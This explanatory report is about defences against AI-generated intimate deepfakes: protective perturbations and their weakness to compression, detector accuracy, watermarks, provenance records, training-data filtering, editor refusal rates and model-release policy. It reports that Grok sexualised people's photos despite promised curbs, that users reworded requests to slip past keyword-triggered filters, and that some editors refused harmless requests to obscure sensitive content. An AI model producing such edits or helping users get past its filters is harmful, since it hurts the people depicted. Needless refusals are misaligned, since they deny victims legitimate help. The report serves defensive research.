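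PGD did poorly on the diffusion models. Baek and colleagues think that each round of noise removal also removes some of the perturbation, and they tested this on DiffAE. PGD changed the output by 0.120 with 10 rounds, 0.038 with 20, and 0.019 with 200. An abuser who chooses a slower, higher-quality setting may therefore weaken the protection without knowing it is there.

Changing the generator also weakened the protection. Average transfer efficiency ranged from about 0.29 to 0.69, and the BRISQUE problem inflates these figures too. Baek and colleagues describe a sharp drop for most pairs of generators and conclude that a high white-box score often means the perturbation is overfitted to one model. Perturbations computed for several generators at once transferred better but were slightly weaker against the generators they were made for.

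### Defences for current editors

The benchmark doesn't include current instruction-based editors such as FLUX.2. These editors take details from the source photo through attention, and recent defences interfere with that step.

Each token in the unfinished picture divides its attention into shares that add up to 1. The token that will show Anna's eye should give most of its attention to the eye in her photo. VETO, the method of Grebe and colleagues, scatters this attention by raising its entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

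entropy = −(sum of *a* × ln *a* over all shares *a*)

Suppose the photo had only four tokens and received all the attention. Attention shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and the eye token gets nearly all its information from the one relevant photo token. Four shares of 0.25 give the maximum entropy, 1.39, and the eye token gets a blend of the whole photo. VETO searches for a faint change to the photo that raises the entropy of attention in both directions between the unfinished picture and the photo. It uses an empty request, and a noisy copy of Anna's photo in place of the unfinished picture, so it doesn't have to guess the stranger's request.

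To protect photos from editing by FLUX.2, VETO changed each colour value by at most 4 brightness levels. This reduced the share of edits within the original scene that human raters judged successful from 89.33% to 0.67%. For edits that put the person in a new scene, the share fell from 88.67% to 7.33%. Protecting photos from FIBO-Edit took changes of up to 12 levels, and new-scene edits still succeeded 16.67% of the time, compared with 58.67% without protection.

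A stranger can also retry an edit that fails. When Grebe and colleagues attempted each edit five times on FLUX.2, the share of edits that succeeded at least once rose from 3.3% to 7.3%, as judged by an AI model. The photos' protection also worked against four other versions of FLUX.2, where between 1.3% and 6.0% of edits succeeded. Protection across versions matters because people often run modified copies of open-weight models.

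An earlier defence, DeContext, reduces the attention that the unfinished picture gives to the photo. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying as Defense*, explain why this can fail. Attention shares must add up to 1, so attention withdrawn from the photo goes to the request and the unfinished picture, and the model can still carry out the request. They instead push attention towards the photo until the model copies it rather than editing it. If a token gives the photo 0.4 of its attention, the penalty they minimise is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The penalty is 0 when the token gives the photo all its attention.

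The researchers tested this protection on FLUX Kontext with 30 AI-generated full-body photos and 15 edit requests for each, mostly for new clothes or scenes. The photos come from a test set designed for defences against nudification, so this experiment is the closest to the abuse described earlier. An AI model judged 81.6% of the edits successful without protection and 5.1% with it. When the researchers reversed the method by reducing attention to the photo in the same layers, 80.7% still succeeded.

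The protection was weaker in other tests. On 20 real portraits, 16.0% of FLUX Kontext edits succeeded despite protection. With FIBO Edit, 18.3% of edits succeeded on protected portraits and 56.4% on protected full-body photos. A rival method protected the full-body photos better.

If the editor only copies the beach photo, the stranger also gets nothing new to share. However, some failed edits on FIBO Edit had visible flaws instead of being clean copies.

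### Compression and resizing again

Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test whether their protection survives compression or resizing. Grebe and colleagues did, and found that VETO's impressive figures apply only to an untouched file. The table shows how often FLUX.2 edits of protected photos succeeded, as a percentage of the rate for unprotected photos that had gone through the same processing. For the last two rows, the researchers computed each perturbation on randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies as well as the original, to help it survive processing.

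| Version of VETO | Untouched | Resized | JPEG | JPEG, then resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 levels | 4% | 93% | 99% | 102% |
| Up to 8 levels, allowing for processing | 3% | 9% | 49% | 55% |
| Up to 16 levels, allowing for processing | 2% | 2% | 10% | 16% |

The last column shows the results after processing that imitates what a social network does to an uploaded photo. The faintest version gave no protection. The strongest version blocked most edits, but it would leave Anna's holiday photo visibly damaged. Its visual difference from the original photo was 0.42 on the LPIPS scale, compared with 0.05 for the faintest version.

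Shrinking a protected photo can weaken the perturbation because it averages neighbouring pixels. If the perturbation raises two pixels by 4 levels and lowers the two next to them by 4, all four may merge into one pixel with no change. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, point out that shared photos often have 10 megapixels or more, while editing models work at about 0.25 to 4 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photo may therefore shrink by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1 in each direction, and the person protecting it can't know which. In their simplified model, a fine random pattern keeps 1/*s*² of its energy after shrinking by a factor *s*, so shrinking by a factor of 4 leaves one sixteenth.

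The usual remedy is to compute the perturbation on randomly chosen sizes, which maximises average protection but neglects the largest and smallest sizes. Guo and colleagues instead select several sizes across the whole range and usually work next on one where protection is weak. They measured success by the LPIPS difference between the edits of the protected and unprotected photos, and reported the result for the worst size. On a small version of FLUX.2, their method scored 0.463, compared with 0.192 for the best published rival. Most of that gain came from how they measure damage to the photo's internal code, since using that measure with random sizes already scored 0.382.

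The tests behind these figures used only two harmless requests, a watercolour and a snowy scene, and didn't measure whether anyone in the picture remained recognisable. In a smaller test, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the worst-size score from 0.398 to 0.150. The method is an advance in protecting resized photos, but it leaves the compression problem largely unsolved.

### Protection without computing for each photo

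All of these methods need a powerful graphics processor. VETO took about 70 seconds per photo on a data-centre processor and used 34 gigabytes of its memory. Guo and colleagues' method took 176 seconds for a large photo. The copying method took 10.78 minutes on FLUX Kontext, though it beat its rivals' final results after about 3.2 minutes.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, avoid computing a new perturbation for each photo by training one that anyone can add to any photo. Huang and colleagues did the same for older face editors. The new perturbation makes a diffusion model treat every photo as a picture of something else, such as the footballer Ronaldo. Training adjusts the perturbation so that the model's response to the photo moves toward its response to a real picture of Ronaldo and away from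 the photo's true content. Once trained, the perturbation takes almost no computing to add.

Lee and colleagues report that their pattern matches or beats several methods that compute a new perturbation for each photo, and that it transfers to other diffusion models. But they designed it around the layers that connect text and image in Stable Diffusion. FLUX.2, a newer model, has a different design, so the pattern may not work on it.

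The tests of VETO, the copying method and the resizing method all used open-weight editors, so they don't show whether a protected photo would resist editing by GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok. Grebe and colleagues chose open-weight models because people can run them without a company's checks. That choice is sensible, but the abuse on X happened through a company's own service, which for weeks refused very few requests.

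### Can people rely on it?

People who want to remove protective perturbations can often do so. But several objections would remain even if nobody could.

Anna has to protect a photo before she shares it, so protection does nothing for the photos of her that are already online. A stranger needs only one unprotected picture, and Anna doesn't control all of them, since friends post group photos and schools and employers publish portraits. A classmate or colleague can also take a new photo of her, so protection helps least when the abuser knows the victim.

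New models are another problem, because Anna's perturbation stays the same once she has posted the photo, while anyone who saves it can wait for a better editor. Abdel Magid and colleagues call protection "a moving target". A defence's effect on newer models is hard to predict. Grebe and colleagues found that PhotoGuard, a defence from 2023, reduced successful edits within the original scene from 89% to 11% on FLUX.2. On FLUX Kontext, an earlier model by the same company, Abdel Magid and colleagues found no benefit on full-body photos, where 81.8% of edits succeeded with PhotoGuard and 81.6% without it. Both teams adapted PhotoGuard to the editor and allowed changes of up to 12 brightness levels, though their photos and requests differed.

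Protective perturbations also put the work on potential victims, who are mostly women and girls. If Anna has 200 photos, protecting them with the full copying method would take about 36 hours of processor time, while someone who wants to abuse one of them can use a cheap nudification website. Anna also has to know that the danger and the defence exist, and people may blame her if she doesn't use it. Baek and colleagues warn that many current methods give a false sense of security, which could lead her to post photos she would otherwise have kept private.

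Grebe and colleagues reply that protection can be useful even when some edits still succeed. Many abusers probably try an easy tool once or twice and don't know how to do more, so a failed edit might put them off. This is a good argument for making casual abuse harder, but it depends on the protection still working after ordinary processing. Compression and resizing happen automatically, so they help even an abuser with no skill. For a photo processed like a social media upload, the middle version of VETO in the table would stop a little under half of the edits that would otherwise succeed. None of these studies tested a working nudification website, so we don't know how well protection works there.

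They also suggest that owners could accept more visible changes in sensitive photos. That helps owners who know which photos are sensitive, but abusers often start from ordinary ones, such as a portrait or a holiday snapshot, and use the image editor to add sensitive content.

Platforms could take over much of the work by protecting photos at upload. A social network could add the perturbation after its own compression and resizing, which would avoid one of the main causes of failure. It could also protect people who have never heard of the technique, and update the photos on its site when a new editor appears, although copies that people had already saved would stay as they were. A network that receives a million photos a day would need about 800 data-centre processors running constantly for VETO, or about 7,500 for the full copying method if its timings held on those processors. A universal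 pattern would take almost no computation to add, but it would first have to work on current editors.

None of these studies tested protection at upload on a real platform. A social network would need a reason to pay for the protection and accept slightly worse pictures. Some networks also offer their own image editors, so they would have to protect users' photos against their own products, as X would have had to do in January 2026.

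## Can an altered image be detected or traced?

Once somebody has altered an unprotected photo of Anna, she may need to prove it. Detection software or people can examine the picture for traces of editing. The editing tool may also have added a hidden watermark or a signed record.

### What detectors look for

Early deepfake detectors relied on hand-picked clues such as unusual blinking or a warped face, according to *LITE* (2026), a study of deepfake detection. Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled real and fake images. They pick up traces such as frequency patterns, blending edges and inconsistent noise.

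Frequency patterns come from how generators build images. StarGAN, for example, finishes by enlarging a small grid to full size. This repeats the same calculation at regular intervals, which can leave a faint, evenly spaced texture. People rarely see it, but it stands out when a program splits the image into waves of different widths.

A face swap has to join the new face to the original picture, and colour and sharpness often change slightly along this blending edge. Researchers can train a detector to find the edge by blending photos with slightly altered copies of themselves. The edge is then the main clue, so the detector can't rely on the quirks of one face-swapping program. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that a detector combining this method with frequency patterns had an AUC in the mid-90s (percent) on a collection of deepfakes it had not trained on. AUC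 is the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, so guessing gives 50%.

A camera's sensor adds fine grain, called noise, to the whole photo. A part pasted in from another picture usually has different noise, and may have been JPEG-compressed a different number of times.

### Why edited photos are harder than generated ones

A detector that judges a picture as a whole has little evidence to work with if a tool replaces only a person's mouth, because most of the picture is still an ordinary photo. A wholly generated image can contain the generator's traces throughout.

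*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on images from current models, including GPT-Image 2, FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The edits removed or replaced objects in real photos, so they aren't a direct test of altered faces. Several of the detectors had scored 91 to 96% on an older collection. The table shows five of them, before and after retraining on images generated by a newer model, Qwen-Image. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fakes.

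| Detector | Generated images | Edited photos | Generated images, after retraining | Edited photos, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 49.8% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 62.2% |
| LTD | 56.0% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 60.6% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 58.2% | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| FPD (Jiang and colleagues' own) | 79.8% | 63.4% | 96.0% | 63.2% |

Before retraining, the detector UniFD correctly identified 98.5% of the real photos in the GPT-Image 2 test but none of the generated images, for a balanced accuracy of about 50%. Retraining on newer images largely solved the problem for generated images but barely helped with edits. Another detector, PROBE, achieved the best result on edits, 70.8%, without this retraining.

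Instruction-based editors cause a different difficulty because they redraw the whole picture, even when the user requests only a small change, as Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing the Edit*. The result has no seam or patch of mismatched grain. None of the detectors they downloaded scored above 58% AUC on edits by Google's Nano Banana. After they trained three of these detectors on such edits, the scores rose to between 98.7% and 100%. But the same three scored only 41 to 70% on a set of photos that Qwen-Image-Edit had edited with the same instructions.

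Nguyen and colleagues cut and recombined 630 edits with their originals to find out what the detectors had learned. They resized and compressed every version the same way, then measured how well two of the detectors could tell each one from the original photo.

| Version of the photo | TruFor | MVSS-Net |
|---|---|---|
| The complete edit | 96.4% | 100% |
| The editor's output with the original content pasted back over the edit | 82.4% | 98.5% |
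| The original photo with only the edited part pasted in | 71.9% | 92.1% |
| The original photo with a reprocessed copy of its own content pasted in | 49.0% | 50.7% |

The detectors were better at spotting pictures whose edit the researchers had undone than pictures that contained only the edit. They were therefore responding mainly to a trace that Nano Banana leaves across the whole image. This explains why accuracy falls on unseen models, since a different editor leaves a different trace. It also means such a detector could flag a genuine photo that someone had only sharpened with AI. Google adds an invisible watermark to Nano Banana's output, and Nguyen and colleagues could not determine whether the trace was just that watermark.

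*Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) compares plausible and odd replacements made by the same editor with the same settings, and finds that software has more trouble locating the plausible ones. Most harmful edits of a person, such as added tears, are meant to look plausible.

### Results on images from real circulation

Laboratory collections contain fakes that researchers made with known tools. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through a free checking service. On these images, the AUC of open-source detectors was 45% lower than on the collections their developers had used. None of them scored above 0.58 without further training.

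Commercial detectors did better, and the best one classified 82% of the images correctly, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025). The researchers got 81% from a simple open-source design by tuning its training on these images more carefully, so much of the commercial advantage may come from better training data.

Detectors probably score somewhat worse on this collection than they would on an ordinary stream of images, because people tend to submit pictures they can't judge themselves. But Chandra and colleagues left out every image their own analysts could not classify, which made the test easier.

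Pirogov and Artemev (2025) studied identity checks in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* and created more than 500,000 deepfake images with current methods. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested exceeded 60% AUC. JPEG compression and image enhancement, both common in legitimate photos, lowered the scores significantly. Jiang and colleagues found that heavy compression also made wholly generated images harder to detect. Moderate compression had little effect on the detector LTD, whose accuracy was 93.2% at JPEG quality 90 and 93.4% at quality 75, but its accuracy fell to 78.3% at quality 50.

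### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a social network checks 10,000 photos, 100 of them altered, using a detector that is right 95% of the time for both real and altered photos.

| | Altered photos | Unaltered photos |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

The detector flags 590 photos, but only 95 (16%) are altered. It raises about five false alarms for every correct one because 5% of the many unaltered photos is more than 95% of the few altered ones. A network that removed every flagged photo would mostly punish users who had posted unaltered photos.

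The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom that checks only suspicious photos. If half of those photos are altered, 95% of its alarms are correct. A lower false alarm rate also helps. If the network's detector still caught 95 of the 100 altered photos but flagged only 1 in 1,000 real ones, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and nine in ten flagged photos would be altered. No detector in the independent tests above came close to that accuracy on edits by an unfamiliar model.

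### Can people tell?

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people classified 20 pictures each as real or AI-generated. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions and were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They improved little when they tried again. Pavão chose difficult images, so people might do better on average ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on fake legal evidence, describes a larger study in several countries, whose participants often performed at or below chance on images, audio and text.

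*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites research in which people judged some AI-generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real faces.

These studies used wholly generated pictures, and there is less evidence on altered photos of real people. In the test by Vicente and colleagues, people mistook about half of StarGAN's small edited portraits for real photos. Current editing models produce far better pictures, so people probably miss more of their edits. Viewers who know Anna might notice a wrong nose, but they couldn't tell from the picture whether she had really cried.

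People are better at spotting fakes when they have time and context. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum where users pool clues, and suggests that a group can succeed where individuals fail. Chandra and colleagues' analysts searched for the original image, read fact-checks and looked for visible flaws. When the team leader rechecked 269 images, the two verdicts differed for 9%, always because one person had chosen "unknown". This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since both could have made the same mistake. It is still far better than what people achieve by looking at a picture for a few seconds.

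### How a watermark works

If the company that makes an image editor watermarks each picture, detection doesn't require guessing. The most widely used watermarking system is Google's SynthID. Google says more than 180 billion images and videos carry the mark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026).

A program can read a mark that nobody can see. In a simplified example, the company starts with a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which contains 786,432 numbers. It raises or lowers each number by one brightness step, following a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. To check a picture for the mark, the program subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each number by the matching +1 or −1, and adds up the results. If the picture's brightness typically varies by 50 steps, its content mostly cancels out, adding or subtracting about 44,000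 (50 × √786,432). The mark adds 786,432, about 18 times as much.

SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe an encoder *f* that adds the mark to a finished picture *x* and a decoder *g* that looks for it. The two train together on this problem:

minimise the average of *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), yes) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), no), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

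Here *τ* is a random everyday change such as cropping or compression, and *ℓ* is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term applies to marked pictures and the second to unmarked ones. The limit *ε* keeps the visible difference *d* small. After training, the company sets a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate very low.

A watermark probably survives compression better than a protective perturbation because it only has to carry a signal to a decoder trained to read it, while a protective perturbation has to disrupt an editing model that someone else built.

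Gowal and colleagues at Google tested a version of SynthID for outside partners on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of changes. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks, and 99.72% when every change was at its harshest setting. The best rival found 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively. The researchers chose the changes themselves, and they concede that no watermark is perfectly secure against deliberate removal. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a study that found even basic alterations can weaken SynthID's signal.

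The mark can also carry a 136-bit message, which could identify the company whose customer made the picture. The message is more fragile. After the everyday changes, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were spread randomly, it would read all 136 bits correctly only 57% of the time (0.9959¹³⁶). Errors probably cluster in badly damaged pictures, so the true share of messages read without error would be higher. A company can also repeat the important bits to guard against errors.

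### How a signed record works

C2PA is an industry standard for provenance records, which users see as Content Credentials. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, a record can include the AI system and model, the time, and whether the tool generated or edited the picture.

The software computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the company. Altering the record makes the signature invalid, and an altered image no longer matches the hash in the record.

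A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the scene is real, because a camera can sign a photo of a screen. The record contains more information than a watermark but is much easier to lose, because the picture can be copied without it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove or break the record. The company therefore began adding SynthID watermarks to its images as well in May 2026.

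### What survives on social networks

In an independent test, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 pictures from X made with GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's checking tool found SynthID in 36 of them, or 18%, and gave no false alarms on pictures made without AI. It found no C2PA records, because X removes them when a user uploads a file. The low SynthID figure is probably a poor measure of the mark's strength, since most of the pictures date from before OpenAI had finished introducing it.

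Few pictures have a provenance record. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, runs a program that checks images for these records. By July 2026, the program had found them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

Platforms also often fail to show users the provenance records they could read. Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and the platforms labeled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, labeling 55%. TikTok labeled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often missed content from theirs. A senior C2PA figure at Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Labeling may have improved since the audit, which took place before legal duties to mark AI content were due to begin in summer 2026.

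Since 7 October 2026, people have been able to check pictures on a public Google website. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and that Apple is to follow. Grok's developer, xAI, isn't on that list. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

### What a missing mark proves

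If the checker finds no mark, Anna has learned very little. Suppose 100 of 200 suspicious pictures are AI-made, and 18% of those have a readable mark, as in the test on X. Then 82 AI-made pictures and all 100 real ones have no mark. The chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is 82 ÷ 182, or 45%, hardly lower than the 50% before the check. If 90% of the AI-made pictures had a readable mark, that chance would fall to 10 ÷ 110, or 9%.

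Wider adoption would therefore make a missing mark more informative, but mainly for ordinary users' pictures. Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip the step that adds the mark, and nudification websites have little reason to include it. OpenAI's checker sensibly reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

A positive result is much stronger evidence that the file came from a tool that adds the watermark, but it doesn't show that the scene is false. A politician could exploit the liar's dividend by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine, incriminating photo and then citing the watermark as proof that the photo is fake. Google's website highlights the parts of a picture that carry the watermark. This may help with partial edits, but not when a tool has redrawn and marked the whole picture. Producing the original photo would still be the best way to rebut the politician's claim.

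### Where detection helps

Detection is most useful to someone who must decide whether to believe a picture and can investigate further. A bank that suspects a face swap can ask for a new video or a branch visit, so a false alarm delays the customer but doesn't lose them the account. Pirogov and Artemev's results suggest that the bank should not approve applicants just because a detector found nothing.

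Journalists can ask the people in the picture about it and look for the original, which exposed the White House's altered photo of Armstrong. Courts can order someone to hand over the original file or testify about how they took the photo. A detector's score alone is poor evidence in court, because an error could discredit a genuine photo or support a false accusation.

Detection helps much less with synthetic intimate images, because they can do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. Proof that the picture is fake could still help Anna with somebody who believes it. A watermark might also help the police trace who made the picture, if it identifies the company whose model was used and that company has kept records of its users. Platforms can find copies to remove by matching pictures against known abusive images, without deciding whether AI made them.

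## What can developers and platforms do?

A fake nude of a real person depends on many companies besides the one that made the model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* identifies 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images and groups them by role.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, and the apps and websites that run them |
| Distribution | The networks, messaging services and sites where people post the images |
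| Discovery | Forums where people teach each other, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models, and providers of web hosting or login services |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors |

The companies that could help limit misuse have different information. The operator of an image editor sees the photo and the request but doesn't know whether the person in the photo agreed to the edit. A social network sees the result but often doesn't know how it was made, and a card company sees only a small payment.

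### Leaving material out of the training data

A model's training data partly determines what it can make. DeepNude, for example, worked only for female bodies. An obvious precaution is therefore to leave sexual images out of the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed images that a classifier had rated as highly sexual, but researchers still got explicit pictures from the model, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

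Removing known CSAM from training data isn't enough either, because a model can combine things it has seen only separately. Child safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images so that those images could be removed from training data. The best method found 94%, so it would miss 3 million in a collection with 50 million pictures of children. The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered collections and tried to generate a child wearing glasses, as a harmless stand-in for abusive material.

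They measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A filter that cuts *r* from 0.9 to 0.2 only raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance from 2 to 14. In the experiments, the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to produce the stand-in with high probability, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. The filter also changed innocent pictures, such as those of playgrounds and mothers.

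These were text-to-image models. Filtering images of children out of the training data would probably protect less in an editor, because the uploaded photo already shows the model what the child looks like. Filtering out sexual content seems more relevant for editors, but such content is hard to define, which is partly why Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children instead.

### Checking requests and pictures

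A company that runs an image editor on its own servers can check the request, the uploaded photo and the finished picture, and refuse at any of these points. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the written rules of three major platforms. All three prohibit unsafe sexual images. Their rules cover hate, violence and sexual content broadly but cover self-harm and political content less thoroughly.

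The researchers then tested whether editors act on such rules. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine general instructions. Three were neutral (such as improving the image quality), three asked the editor to obscure something sensitive, and three had a harmful purpose. The models date from 2025, so current versions may behave differently.

| Editor | Harmful requests blocked | Neutral edits of unsafe pictures blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
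|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen, on the company's servers | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filters in Gemini and GPT Image responded mainly to the words of a request rather than to the picture. Gemini let through 13.1% of harmful requests for safe pictures and 12.7% for unsafe ones. Both editors also refused about a fifth of requests to obscure something in an unsafe picture, which is the kind of edit a victim might want. GPT Image blocked one harmful instruction every time but carried out another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation software rated the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals. Users can learn to avoid such words, and Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which Grok's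 users did so.

The editors were better at recognising sexual pictures than other unsafe ones. That helps when somebody uploads a nude, but Anna's beach photo is harmless until the model edits it. A check that compares the edited picture with the upload could detect that the model had removed her clothes, even if the request sounded innocent. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether an editor accepted a request, not what it produced, and sexual content was one of their 11 categories. The 87.1% therefore does not measure how often Gemini refuses to undress people.

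Journalists have tested this more directly, though on a small scale. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok requests after X announced its restrictions. Grok still sexualised some of the people, even when the reporters said those people had not consented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, according to The Independent. In a later test by *Wired*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude refused, while Gemini refused one request but carried out another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

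So most leading companies can refuse a plain request when they choose to, but their filters may still fail against a persistent user. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that *Wired* had earlier found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to change women's clothes in photos to bikinis.

An operator could also limit what anyone can do to an uploaded face. The simplest rule is to refuse all sexual or revealing edits of real people, since software can't tell from a photo whether the person consented. This would also stop some people from editing pictures of themselves or of a model who had agreed. A narrower rule would allow such edits only if the uploaded face matches a live selfie of the user. This would make it harder for a stranger to use Anna's photo, but users would have to hand over biometric data, and a live face swap might pass the check. None of the tests above covered a system like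 this.

Even a good filter is not enough on its own. If an image editing model blocks 87.1% of a million harmful requests, it still carries out 129,000, and users can rephrase the ones it blocked. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation. Operators can also suspend users who keep making harmful requests.

### What changes when people can download the model

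Alibaba's hosted editor is based on the same Qwen model that anyone can download. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the downloaded version carried out all 5,940 requests, so any blocking by the hosted editor came from the service around the model. That service blocked little, so running the downloaded version instead removes little protection. Much more protection would be lost with a model whose hosted version had strict filters.

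A developer can package a filter with an open-weight model, but users can delete the filter. The developer also can't see requests, suspend users or repair copies that people have already saved. Changes to the model itself last longer, but users may still be able to undo them. Creţu and colleagues found that even if a filter removed every image of children from the training data, further training could restore the model's ability to generate such images. They conclude that current filters of this kind offer limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones.

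### Should developers publish code and weights?

People who favour publishing models can point to most of the defence research in this report. Researchers could test protective perturbations on StarGAN and FLUX.2 because both were available to download. Yang and colleagues could separate Alibaba's filter from its model for the same reason. Fontana and colleagues used an open-weight model on their own computers to find abusive images, so they didn't have to send victims' pictures to an AI company. Small firms and hospitals can also adapt a published model without asking for permission. Keeping a model closed doesn't make it safe either, as the misuse of Grok showed.

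One argument for withholding a model is that nobody can recall it after release. A company can correct a bad filter in a day, but DeepNude kept circulating after its developer withdrew it. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted just under 15 million downloads of the nearly 35,000 models made to imitate real people. Of the more than 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Most of the people who bear this risk had no say in the release. Research on defences doesn't require a public release either, since a developer can give vetted researchers access first and release the weights later, or never.

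How much withholding a model's weights achieves depends on the model. Keeping StarGAN's weights private would have done little once its code was public, because anyone could cheaply train it again. A large editor costs far more to train, so most people could not reproduce it if its weights were kept private. But if a similar model is already available, withholding another prevents little abuse. The argument for withholding is therefore strongest when a model would be the first available for download that does something new or makes it much easier.

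Nobody has measured how much abuse a particular model release caused. Nudification websites generally don't disclose which models they run, so it is hard to study even whether a release contributed to abuse.

Research venues mostly ask authors to explain how they have handled ethical risks. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist covering harmful uses and safeguards for releasing high-risk models, such as image generators. They can answer "no" if they give a reason. USENIX Security, another conference, requires a discussion of ethics but also expects authors to share their data and code, and these aims can conflict. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, writing for a different venue, dealt with this conflict by publishing their data and code but withholding the names of two abusive websites, which other researchers can request. Such rules make authors think about misuse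 before publication, but they give a conference no control over a model afterwards.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Model hosts have some of the control that developers lose. In spring 2025 a large host banned all models that reproduce real people. Hosts had already prohibited non-consensual sexual content, but *Deepfakes on Demand* found loopholes and weak enforcement. A complete ban should be easier to enforce because moderators no longer have to guess what a model is for.

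Users responded to the ban by copying more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. That is about a seventh of the nearly 35,000 counted earlier, so the ban may have made many of the others harder to find, although copies could also exist elsewhere. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and related tools in July and August, and suggest that sharing had moved there. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they include no baseline from before it. Three-quarters of the requests for resources in that discussion were for tools to make images independently, which suggests that users value tools that no company can switch off.

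App stores reach people with less technical skill. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, set up four accounts for an invented 13-year-old boy. It found 135 apps that could undress a person in a photo or put them in a sexual picture or video. The accounts with parental controls could still download dozens of them. Apple and Google both rely on developers to describe their own apps for the age rating. Their stores blocked some obvious search terms but also showed the boy's accounts ads for such apps.

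The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals cover all uses of the apps, not only nudification. The group's January report gave 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue for a smaller set of apps. Nudification is very unlikely to have grown that fast, so the later set probably includes some very popular general editing apps.

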